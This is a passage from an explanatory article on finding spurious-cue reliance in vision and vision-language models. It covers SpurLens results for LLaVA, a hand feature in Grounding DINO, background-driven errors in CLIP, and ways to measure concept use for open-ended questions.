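The false reports are a clearer sign of bias than the lower recognition rate without the cue, which may have other causes, such as smaller or partly hidden objects. Choosing the largest of many gaps also exaggerates the effect, although a comparison with a random baseline suggested that the gaps were not just noise. When people checked the detector on COCO pictures, they agreed with it about whether the cue was present 93% of the time.

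Changing the instructions did not solve the problem. Telling LLaVA to focus on key details and avoid misleading backgrounds raised its rate of false reports when a cue was present from 12.5% to 24.6%. Asking it to describe the picture first lowered the rate to 5.6%, but mostly because it became less likely to answer "yes". Its recognition of real objects without the cue also fell, from 85.2% to 72.0%.

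Part of the bias probably arises before the model produces any words. Hosseini and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the output of a vision encoder, the part of the model that processes the picture, and again found that recognition was better when the cue was present.

### A "hand" unit in an object detector

SpurLens can only test cues that GPT-4 proposes, but looking inside a model can reveal others. In *BlueGlass*, Nandigramwar, Qutub and Scholl (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder on Grounding DINO, which draws boxes around objects that a user names. They then looked at the 64 boxes that activated each feature most.

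One feature responded to hands. It was often active when the detector reported a knife or a mobile phone, even in pictures where the object was missing or unclear. The researchers suggest that the detector may use the hand as a shortcut.

This is evidence that the hand feature activates, but not that it is relevant to the detector's output. To check whether the detector relies on the hand, an investigator could switch the feature off and count how many false and correct knife detections disappear. Running the detector on pictures of empty hands would show whether a hand is enough to produce a false detection.

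### Masking concept regions in CLIP

CLIP can label a picture by matching it with any texts the user supplies. *Concept Regions Matter* (Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi) measures which regions of the picture support a match. CLIP divides a picture into small patches, and the method groups patches with similar internal representations. It then blocks the model's access to one group at a time and records how far the match score falls. Each group's importance is its share of the total fall.

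Suppose a photograph has a similarity of 0.30 to "a photo of a spider", with these invented results:

| Blocked region | Similarity | Fall | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web | 0.24 | 0.06 | 60% |
| Spider's body | 0.27 | 0.03 | 30% |
| Leaves | 0.29 | 0.01 | 10% |

When CLIP gives a wrong answer, the researchers compare the important regions with an outline of the object. They call the error background-driven if those regions lie mostly outside the outline.

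They applied the same check to CounterAnimals, a set of animal photographs divided into an "easy" and a "hard" part. The hard part is meant to test how CLIP handles unusual backgrounds. CLIP misclassified 32.1% of the easy pictures and 46.6% of the hard ones, but the background caused only about 6% of the errors on the easy pictures and 7% on the hard ones. About 60% of all errors were confusions between similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah. Lower accuracy on unusual backgrounds is therefore poor evidence that a model relies on the usual ones.

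The researchers then generated pictures of 33 kinds of object against 20 backgrounds each and tested 18 versions of CLIP. The share of errors driven by the background ranged from 14% to 36% across versions, and rose to between 28% and 51% when the objects were made smaller. Part of this increase may come from the measurement, because a small object leaves more background for the important regions to fall on. These results also matter for audits of other models, since SemanticLens, ConceptScope and BEE all use CLIP to link pictures with concepts.

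### Expected concepts for each question

A model that answers in words has no fixed classes, so an investigator can't list the concepts expected for each class. Whether the model should use the concept "web" depends on what the user asks.

| Question about a photograph | Should the model use the web? | Should the model use the legs? |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a spider in this picture? | Only as a hint | Yes |
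| What made the pattern on this fence? | Yes | Only as a hint |
| How many legs does this animal have? | No | Yes |

The investigator also needs a replacement for the class score. SpurLens uses the share of "yes" answers, which works for questions about whether something is present. For other questions, an investigator can compare the probabilities of two possible answers. In their grammar tests, for example, Marks and colleagues subtracted the probability of "are" from that of "is" after the words "The parents".

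For the question "What animal is this?", the measure could be the probability of "spider" minus that of "beetle". If the probabilities are 0.60 and 0.30 with the web in the image, and 0.45 and 0.40 after the investigator paints it out, the difference falls from 0.30 to 0.05, so the web contributed 0.25.

The choice of answers to compare affects the result. Painting out the web might change the balance between "spider" and "beetle" but not between "spider" and "scorpion". The model might also answer "tarantula" or "arachnid", so the investigator has to decide in advance which words count as "spider".
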